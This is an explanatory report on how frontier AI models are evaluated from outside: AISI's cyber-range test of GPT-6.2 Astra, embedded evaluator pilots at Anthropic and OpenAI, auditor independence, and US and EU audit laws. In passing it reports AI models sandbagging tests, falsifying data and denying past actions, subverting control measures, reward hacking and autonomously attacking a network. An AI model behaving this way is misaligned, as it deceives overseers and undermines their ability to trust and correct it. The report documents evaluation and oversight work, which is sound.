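An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. That is a small sample, but a model with a true success rate below about 78 per cent on this network would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. AISI was also struck that both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen before in its ranges.

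The network was easier to attack than a real one in some respects. It had automated security controls, but no security team was watching, so the test could not show whether the models would have escaped detection. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will separately test attacks from outside the network and from a foothold inside it.

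These limits help to reconcile AISI's result with a less alarming one from Irregular, a private security company. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could find and exploit serious flaws but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gave the model 52 per cent for evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51, whereas AISI's Zero Energy range had no defenders to evade. However, AISI's harder range showed a difference between the models that easier exercises could not have shown. The two models scored 100 and 94 per cent on Irregular's short network attack exercises, but on Zero Energy one always succeeded and the other always failed.

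### Who used the finding

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that progress in frontier models changes the risks for all organisations. Constantin reports that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience now. The warning drew on a year of developments, so the test was probably not its only cause. Government security staff were already relying on AISI's work by June, when the UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* cited AISI's evaluations of earlier models in an account of using AI for cyber defence.

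The NCSC had reviewed the network before any model attacked it, and an audience rarely gets to inspect a test that closely. It may therefore not have trusted the result because of AISI's name. The two bodies also belong to the same government. The quick response is good evidence of what an institute inside the state can achieve, but much weaker evidence that officials believe a finding just because a state body reports it.

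OpenAI had less to learn from the result because it had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk, the top level of its own safety framework, in a document published on 17 November. AISI said its results supported the rating. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards and extra vetting for users who want broader help with security work. AISI agreed with the lab, as METR did with the main conclusions of Anthropic's risk reports, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a state institute contradicted a lab about a model ready for sale.

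AISI's standing was most visible two days before it published the test. On 29 November it sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a separate warning about AI, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The next day he read passages from it to a parliamentary committee, including one on labs using AI to build their next models, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). That same day, the Prime Minister's Office called on nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI (*Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026).

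The letter may have done more to give Burnham an occasion to speak than to change his mind. He already planned to put AI at the centre of Britain's work in the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Liam Byrne, the MP who asked about the letter, had signed a committee report a fortnight earlier that set out many of the same principles. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Burnham also told the committee that AI had assisted an attack on the work and pensions ministry the week before. Still, a letter from a small campaign group would be unlikely to reach a prime minister on a Sunday and Parliament on the Monday.

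### Could a small non-profit have done it?

Knight's main argument for government testing, as she told Lawfare, was that governments have a lot to spend, while many independent researchers cannot afford the computing that serious safety research requires. In this case, the models cost very little to run. If the median costs are close to the averages, the 23 successful runs cost about $6,700 in total, less than a thousandth of METR's budget for 2025.

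The network would have cost a non-profit more. AISI has not published the cost of building Zero Energy, but five months of specialist work would take up a large part of a small group's year. The group would also have needed several copies of the network, because AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and 12 runs of about 15 hours each would take nearly eight days one after another. A group could buy some of what it needed, since SpecterOps offers dozens of ready-made networks and builds others to order (SpecterOps, *Cyber Ranges for AI*). AISI also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run its evaluations.

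Testers could not simply have bought access to the model, however. They needed GPT-6.2 Astra before its release and without its cyber safeguards, and only OpenAI could supply that version. A non-profit might have obtained it, since four companies gave METR access to internal models for its Frontier Risk Report. But after the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, a lab would have good reason to be selective about who runs an unrestricted hacking model.

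A group of METR's size could probably have produced this finding if it had a lab's trust and, at a guess, a million dollars for the network. It would have had more difficulty getting the national cyber agency to warn the country on the day of publication. The best remedy might be to ask the agency to review the network before the test, as AISI did, so that officials could judge the method for themselves. This would require contacts and patience more than a large staff.

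### Withdrawal, national interest and changes of government

A lab that gives access voluntarily can stop giving it, and the reports from 2024 suggest that a government can do little about that. AISI had no statutory footing then. Its officials told Hersey that promised government legislation would make it easier to work with more companies. They also said that labs come because the institute is good, but that gives a lab a reason to cooperate only while cooperation helps it. A lab with a dangerous model and a close rival might decide that it can't spare another week for testing.

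Governments also have a conflict of interest because they want their own AI companies to succeed. AISI argues that outside evaluations often have legitimacy because the evaluators have no conflicts of interest. This is a fair answer to concerns about payment from labs, but not to concerns about a government's interest in its national industry. The conflict is strongest for CAISI, which takes direction from the commerce secretary and tests American companies' products. According to NIST, the agreements with labs are also meant to help the government understand international AI competition. This doesn't prove that CAISI has softened a result, and CAISI did find embarrassing flaws in an OpenAI product. AISI has less interest in OpenAI's success, although British ministers also seek investment from American labs.

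Knight saw no conflict between safety and industry. She said Raimondo used to talk of safety leading to trust, trust to adoption and adoption to innovation. If that is right, an institute that hid a serious danger would harm the industry it wanted to help. The argument is stronger over ten years than over one product launch, because delaying a launch is certain to do some harm, while a hidden flaw may never do any.

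Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to settle the matter. NIST announced how many evaluations CAISI had done but not their results. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but decided not to publish it, as Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*. There can be good security reasons for withholding such information, but a sceptic who suspects a political motive cannot check. People who distrust the administration may also discount the findings, for the same reason that Spanish mayors ignored advice from the other side's think tank.

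A new government can also rewrite an institute's mandate. The American institute grew out of an executive order under one president, and the next president's officials changed its name, its instructions and its agreements with the labs. Asked about the British change of name, Knight replied that "safety" had been a bit of a misnomer for the American institute, since its aim was always to guard against risks so that innovation could go faster. She said that many of the institutes had concentrated on national security and public safety and that she had seen no change in their work, although she was speaking before the American renaming. The continuing tests of cyber and weapons risks support her. But the institutes' research on other subjects, such as manipulation, is less protected from a minister who considers it a distraction. The British institute, at least, has kept its access to the prime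 minister under both Sunak, a Conservative, and Burnham, who is Labour.

### Why AISI does not call models safe

AISI does not think its tests can certify that a model is safe, and in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* it called the science too immature for that. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but when a model fails, the testers may only have used the wrong prompt, given it poor tools or stopped too early. AISI described the Astra models' results as "a floor, not a ceiling", and said that GPT-5.6 Sol might have broken into Zero Energy with more time or different instructions.

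Time also limits what AISI can test. AISI wrote that quick automated tests take one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that the most thorough tests, in which experts attack the model by hand, can take several weeks. If a lab offers a model a week before launch, AISI has to choose a few dangers to look for. Knight added that no test of a general-purpose model could guarantee safety, because the risk also depends on who uses the model and for what.

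State backing could make this caution easier to overlook. Even METR, a small charity with no official role, had to explain that it had never audited GPT-4. More people may assume that a model has been approved if a government institute has tested it. AISI, however, told Burnham in its letter that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems.

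## How Anthropic and OpenAI chose outside evaluators in autumn 2026

AISI often has only days or weeks with a nearly finished model. In September 2026 the heads of several labs promised outside evaluators much more access. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding evaluators. Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also supported the idea. By then the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, and Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) described growing pressure on AI developers from regulators, companies and researchers.

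Anthropic first named the large consulting firm Accenture, while OpenAI picked four specialist groups. Both labs also chose METR. A general preference for either large or small evaluators would not explain both labs' choices.

### Anthropic: Accenture, METR and SecureBio

Anthropic announced the Accenture deal on 18 September. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will attack the models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intended) and test their safeguards. Anthropic said that embedded evaluators in general can observe a model during training, follow the company's decisions about building and using it, and talk directly to employees. They could then check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. Many details were still undecided, and there were no standards for what such evaluators may see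 or how they should report it.

Anthropic said it chose Accenture for its knowledge of how businesses use AI, but the two companies also do a lot of business together. In December 2025 they set up a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) expected about 30,000 Accenture staff to be trained on Claude, more than 800 times METR's workforce. According to Stanciuc, Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by the time of the evaluation deal. Anthropic may have chosen Accenture because it was big enough to supply evaluators for years, or because it was already a partner. These explanations are hard to separate because only a huge firm could have become such a large customer.

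On 15 October Anthropic announced that it was also giving METR employee-like access and working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October METR had people at Anthropic who together did the work of roughly two and a half full-time employees. METR had therefore started five weeks before Anthropic named Accenture.

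To find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

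### OpenAI: Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce

OpenAI named its four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which also set out protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. One of them, Goodfire, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. They are meant to complement OpenAI's safety cases, which are its own structured arguments that its work is safe enough. Each group's access depends on what its evaluation needs. OpenAI described the evaluators by their tasks, and each task is close to what the group already specialises in.

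| Evaluator and lab | People and time | Subject | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | number unknown; investment planned over five years | model testing, alignment, safeguards | Anthropic pays | terms unknown |
| METR at Anthropic | about 2.5 full-time staff, 11 weeks | how far AI speeds up Anthropic's research | none; free use of Claude | public report; Anthropic may redact non-public information |
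| Apollo at OpenAI | six people, four months | whether models secretly work against their developers | unknown | two public reports; OpenAI may request redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | unknown | what happens inside models during training | unknown | mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |
| METR at OpenAI | unknown | misbehaviour in one training run; monitoring | none, under METR's own rules | terms unknown |
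| Transluce at OpenAI | six weeks; number unknown | OpenAI's own alignment tests | none; OpenAI covers computing | public report, but nothing on internal-only models |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it does well. METR can set its own priorities and search for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed that METR will check how well OpenAI's monitoring detects misbehaving agents, which METR has done once before.

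Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually full terms. Transluce staff have six weeks with a handful of models, starting in early December and including Christmas and New Year. They can read the models' raw reasoning and examine OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended). OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

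The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish any results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, even though such models are a main reason for embedding evaluators. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. Its complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside OpenAI's management will see them, and it can also take complaints to that committee. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment after the pilot, in early 2027.

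Goodfire only loosely fits the definition of an outside evaluator. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also mentions a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire knows that OpenAI might make another offer.

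These pilots involve little work. Apollo's, with six people for four months, takes two person-years, and METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic come to about half a person-year. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, which is a guess, Apollo's pilot costs about $1 million. Anthropic and Accenture together expect to invest at least $400 million a year. Even a tenth of that, spent on evaluators inside Anthropic, would fund the equivalent of 40 pilots like Apollo's every year. A firm like Accenture could watch a lab continuously, which groups the size of METR cannot do with their present staff.

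### Apollo's pilot in detail

The Bletchley summit in November 2023 gave Apollo Research, then about five months old, an audience it might otherwise have taken years to reach. For the summit, Apollo built a demonstration of a language model strategically deceiving its user under pressure. Apollo lists the BBC and Bloomberg among the outlets that mentioned the work, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio cited it in a statement for a US Senate forum.

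By 2025 Apollo was assessing models for both labs. It found evidence that a test version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had deliberately underperformed, and that the model was often aware of being tested. It concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data or denied its previous actions, but probably could not cause a catastrophe by scheming. Apollo and OpenAI had also worked together on research into training meant to prevent scheming. So when OpenAI chose evaluators, it already had a working relationship with Apollo and a long record to judge it by.

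Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They are looking for subversion, meaning that a model tries to undermine the methods that keep it, or the models that come after it, under control. They will test four claims:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and deliberate attacks do not bring it out.
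- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect it.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed this approach in September. A developer makes specific claims about safety, and evaluators try to verify or disprove them. This makes it harder for the lab to dismiss an unwelcome result as a matter of opinion, but a danger that nobody has turned into a claim may get no attention. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if labs ignored their findings when making decisions.

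For the first stage, OpenAI promised selected models, including unreleased ones, and checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). It also promised training data, test results, records of behaviour its monitors had flagged, and conversations with researchers. Apollo will publish one report on whether training rewards subversion and another on the remaining claims. Both will list the questions Apollo could not assess.

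OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Interviews have a stricter rule, under which Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently.

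If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could report this only if it found the gap in the system's records or OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how that limited Apollo's conclusions. Labs have a fair reason for a rule like this, because employees misremember things and may not know about work in other teams. But it gives OpenAI the most control over evidence that only employees can provide.

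### The dispute over access

None of this satisfied researchers who had taken Altman's promise literally. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff could talk freely only to people OpenAI had approved in advance. If anyone else approached them, they had to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. Von Arx thought interviews were important because employees "tell you what you're missing". She also objected that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work.

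OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators could ask to speak to more employees, and there was a process for confirming what they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

A list of approved employees also helps only if those employees speak freely. OpenAI has reportedly dismissed researchers whom it accused of sharing information with METR. The dismissals were not necessarily retaliation against METR, since any company might dismiss staff who leaked its secrets, but employees who have heard about them may be less willing to volunteer bad news, especially if they don't know exactly what the agreement allows.

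Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, called the four groups good picks and credible partners, and was glad that OpenAI had done this voluntarily. But he thought the pilot clearly fell short of employee-level access, and Transluce itself wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, a set of commitments by AI companies, without mentioning Altman's pledge of 12 September, and Mowshowitz read this as a retreat.

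The argument sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, calling this a mischaracterisation of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence the decision while talks continued.

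The word "initial" may explain part of the disagreement, since OpenAI had specified access only for the first stage. But Apollo could learn little from one part of one model's training about whether models subvert their controls during internal use, which it was also supposed to assess. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was too limited to assess the claims and less than OpenAI had announced. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

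Apollo accepted those terms anyway, perhaps because an evaluator learns more from partial access than from none. It also complained publicly while it still needed OpenAI's cooperation. Chen's reply shows that such complaints can irritate a lab, although OpenAI had not ended the pilot by 5 December.

### Why a large auditor might be more honest

Apollo needs OpenAI far more than the reverse. The best argument that size makes an evaluator more independent is that a large firm can more easily withstand losing a client. Linda DeAngelo, an accounting scholar, made this argument about financial auditors in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981).

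DeAngelo argues that audit quality depends on the chance that the auditor both finds a problem and reports it. Her argument about size concerns the reporting. After spending much of the first year learning how a client keeps its books, an auditor can do the job more cheaply than a newcomer could, so the client is worth keeping. The client can threaten to leave, which gives the auditor a reason to hide a bad finding. But if the truth comes out, other clients may leave because investors will no longer trust accounts the auditor has signed. An auditor with more other business therefore has more to lose by hiding a finding.

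An auditor who cares only about money will be tempted to hide a finding when

*R* > *p* × *L*

where *R* is the business it would lose by reporting the finding, *p* is the chance that somebody exposes the cover-up, and *L* is the other business it would then lose. Suppose the chance of exposure is 30 per cent. All the amounts below are invented.

| Auditor | Business kept by hiding the finding | Expected loss elsewhere | Tempted? |
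|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm with two $5m clients | $5m | 0.3 × $5m = $1.5m | yes |
| Large firm with $1bn of other business, a tenth of it at stake | $5m | 0.3 × $100m = $30m | no |
| The same large firm, also selling the client $200m of consulting | $205m | 0.3 × $100m = $30m | yes |

The small firm risks $1.5 million to keep $5 million, so it gains financially by hiding the finding. The large firm would be foolish to hide it, because it would risk $30 million for the same $5 million. But once the large firm also sells the client $200 million of consulting, it has more reason to hide the finding than the small firm does. A higher chance of exposure would not help much. At 60 per cent, the large firm would expect to lose $60 million elsewhere, still far less than the $205 million it would keep from this client.

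The argument therefore depends on how much of an auditor's business comes from one client. A large firm is in a strong position if it has thousands of unrelated clients, but may not be if one client is very valuable.

#### Arthur Andersen

By this reasoning, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, should have been safe. In 2000 it earned about $25 million from auditing Enron, an American energy company, and about $27 million from other work for it, out of worldwide revenue of around $9 billion. If exposure would have lost Andersen a tenth of that revenue, and the chance of exposure was 30 per cent, its expected loss from covering for Enron was about $270 million, roughly five times what Enron paid it. In early 2001 its partners discussed the possibility of Enron's fees reaching $100 million a year, still well below $270 million.

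Enron had hidden large debts, and Andersen had approved its accounts. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The following year a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Andersen had almost everything to lose, but that did not protect Enron's investors.

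One likely reason is that firms don't make these decisions as a whole. Enron was much more important to the partners in Houston who handled the account than to the rest of the firm, but colleagues elsewhere suffered most of the damage. The US Congress responded in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 by banning auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

#### Accenture

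Accenture was Andersen's consulting arm until it broke away the year before Enron collapsed. Its yearly revenue is now about $70 billion. If being caught in a cover-up at Anthropic would lose Accenture a tenth of that, a 30 per cent chance of exposure would mean an expected loss of $2.1 billion, which is probably enough to keep the firm honest.

A tenth may be far too high, though. Most of Accenture's clients hire it to install software or run their systems, and many might not care that it had been too lenient with an AI lab. If the scandal endangered only 1 per cent of its revenue, the expected loss would be $210 million. Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on embedded evaluation, though it's unclear how much of this will go to Accenture. Accenture also has a practice built around Claude, which might lose clients if Accenture's evaluators said Claude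 was dangerous.

Accenture does have good reason to want to know about Claude's dangers, because it puts Claude into so many of its clients' systems that it will share the blame if Claude fails. But it could act on that knowledge privately, by asking Anthropic for a fix without telling the public. And the Faculty staff inside Anthropic would presumably depend on this contract much more than Accenture does, as the Houston partners depended on Enron.

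#### Unpaid evaluators

An evaluator that refuses a lab's money can still lose access to the lab's models. For example, a non-profit might receive $8 million a year from donors and lose half of that if they learned that it had hidden a finding. With a 30 per cent chance of exposure, it would expect to lose $1.2 million by hiding the finding. If access to one lab's models is worth $2 million a year to its research, it would still be tempted to hide the finding to keep that access.

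DeAngelo's reasoning may also apply less well to labs than to companies with shareholders. An auditor's other clients drop it after a cover-up because they need investors to believe their accounts. A frontier lab that learns an evaluator was lenient towards a competitor has no such reason to drop the evaluator, and might prefer a lenient one. Only a handful of frontier labs exist, so an evaluator also can't protect itself by having thousands of them as clients. Donors, governments and the press would have to punish lenient evaluators instead.

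METR's recent work is mildly reassuring. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the danger of AI automating research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this disagreement even though it valued its access to Anthropic. As with its earlier criticisms, however, it accepted the conclusion that mattered most to Anthropic.

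### What evaluators asked for

On the day of the Accenture announcement, the AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked labs to meet five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent and control what their reports say. Labs do not own them, do no other significant business with them and do not make payment depend on the findings.
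- Each lab embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators can be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Redactions are temporary and narrow, and evaluators can speak directly to the company's board.
- Labs do not retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding continues even after such findings.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, apart from customers' sensitive data.

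The conditions do not include size. The Accenture deal appears to break the rule against other business, which resembles the American ban on auditors consulting for their audit clients. OpenAI's pilots do better on that rule, with the possible exception of Goodfire, but fall well short on access. The ban on Transluce reporting about internal models also exceeds the redactions the letter would allow.

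The signatories had a stake in who should get this work. They included the chief executive of Transluce and staff of METR and SecureBio, although all signed in a personal capacity. A rule against other business with the lab would exclude consulting firms like Accenture and leave more work for specialist non-profits. Andersen's history still supports such a rule, but it may exclude the firms with enough people to evaluate several labs continuously, because those firms often want to sell the labs other services.

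The letter also shows how little bargaining power evaluators have. Transluce's chief executive signed it in September, but by mid-November Transluce had accepted much less from OpenAI. Transluce acknowledged this and called the pilot a first step. If an evaluator had insisted on all five conditions, OpenAI might have chosen another one.

Anthropic largely agrees with its critics about funding. According to Stanciuc, it pays Accenture directly only because the pooled or government funding it would prefer does not exist yet. Several labs would pay into a pooled fund, and an independent body would pay the evaluators from it, so an evaluator that displeased one lab would keep its income. In DeAngelo's terms, the fee would no longer be part of *R*.

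For Accenture, however, the fee may not be the largest part of *R*. Its business helping clients use Claude would be the same whoever paid for the evaluations. So pooled funding would help most with an evaluator that has no other business with the lab, such as Apollo when it charges for evaluations. It would not address access, which worries METR and Transluce more than fees do, since they don't charge any.

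### When the evidence is redacted

METR published its findings from Anthropic on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. Its main estimate, based on a combined score from many tests, was 1.9 times the earlier speed, with an uncertainty range of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but was very unsure.

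Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

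Redactions like these make an evaluator's reputation more important. The science journalists who ignored a university's prestige could read a description of each study, and Thorstad could judge Palisade's shutdown tests because Palisade had published its methods. A reader of METR's assessment has to decide how far to trust METR. This favours well-regarded organisations of any size. It also makes their independence matter more, because fewer people could catch them hiding something.

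People in the field took the assessment seriously. NPR reports that it raised concerns about how close labs were to having AI build ever more powerful models by itself, and some called for new regulation. METR produced the assessment with the equivalent of two and a half people, but METR also had a famous chart and a four-year record of work with the labs. An unknown group publishing the same estimate without most of the best evidence for it would probably have persuaded far fewer readers.

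## Whether governments adopt audits: California, New York, the EU and the White House accord

A lab that invites evaluators in can also limit what they see or send them away. A law requiring annual audits would take some of that choice from the lab. Since 2024, legislators in California, New York and Illinois have considered such laws, but only Illinois has passed one.

The two common explanations for why audit laws fail have different implications for donors. If lawmakers follow prominent advocates, large, well-known organisations should get these laws passed more often than small ones. But if lawmakers hesitate because hardly anyone is qualified to audit a frontier lab, the size of any one advocate matters less than the size of the auditing field, and donors would do more good by funding auditor training than by enlarging a campaign group.

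### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Under the first version, developers of very large models would have certified their own compliance each year, under penalty of perjury, with no outside audit. Amendments that summer added an annual independent audit and required a state agency to write binding rules for the auditors.

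California's SB 1047 had three sponsors, meaning outside groups that helped to write the bill and campaigned for it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security Action California and Encode, which Sneha Revanur had founded as a teenager. Fortune described Encode in 2025 as a three-person non-profit. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Among prominent AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it.

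Both houses passed the bill comfortably, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialised models were as dangerous. He also objected that it didn't take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He mentioned neither the audits nor a shortage of auditors. The message may have left out his real reasons, and some of the state's richest companies had lobbied against the bill, but his stated reasons don't support the idea that a lack of auditors led him to veto it.

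Newsom then asked Li and two other prominent academics what California should do instead. Their June 2025 report proposed an approach that *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes as letting companies design and disclose their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. Institutional standing seems to have mattered, because the governor turned to people from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment rather than to the bill's sponsors.

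Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. A version from mid-2025 would have required annual audits from 2030, which suggests he expected auditors to need years to prepare. Newsom signed the bill that September without the audit requirement. Encode and Economic Security Action California were sponsors again, joined by another non-profit, the Secure AI Project. Under the final law, large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but nobody audits their compliance.

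Groups as small as Encode had therefore helped get two major AI bills through the legislature in California, where most of the labs are based, but no audit requirement had become law.

### New York

New York's RAISE Act also lost its audit clause. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in 2025, and Encode, Hinton and Bengio supported it. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), the state initially passed an audit requirement like the one Illinois later adopted, then quietly dropped it after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence.

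Industry pressure may be only part of the explanation. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that New York brought Bores's bill into line with California's law a few months after that law passed. California's law had no audit requirement, so New York would have had to drop its own to match. If that is why New York dropped it, the defeat of audits in California contributed to their defeat in New York.

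Sources disagree on whether the final text of New York's law requires an audit. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York requires a single audit once a developer becomes large enough. The law firm Cooley (2026), which compared the three states' laws, found no audit requirement in New York's, and NYU Stern agrees. PYMNTS may have been describing an older draft.

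### Illinois

Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, with the Republican leaders of both chambers among the co-sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

Illinois's AI safety law covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year to report on whether they have substantially complied with the law, explain any deviations and assess their internal controls. They must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within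 30 days.

NYU Stern points out that this kind of audit only checks whether a lab follows its own published safety framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether the framework is good or test what the model can do. A lab can easily keep vague commitments. NYU Stern gives the example of a company promising that it "may also solicit external expert input", which an auditor could never find the company had broken.

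The penalties are small as well. A developer that skips its audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with the minimum annual revenue of $500 million, the first fine would be at most 0.2 per cent of revenue.

Pritzker said on social media that Big Tech had to be held accountable. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told Capitol News Illinois that the law protects against the most catastrophic risks of advanced AI. In WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, he also described state laws as a way to make federal legislation more likely. None of these reasons depends on who recommended the audit.

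### Europe's exception for labs that can't find an evaluator

The EU dealt with the shortage of evaluators most explicitly. Its AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models, but doesn't say in detail how. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission and finished in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Bengio was one of the chairs of the drafting groups.

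Companies that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model that poses systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if the company looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The Code suggests a public call lasting 20 working days as one way to look. A company that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

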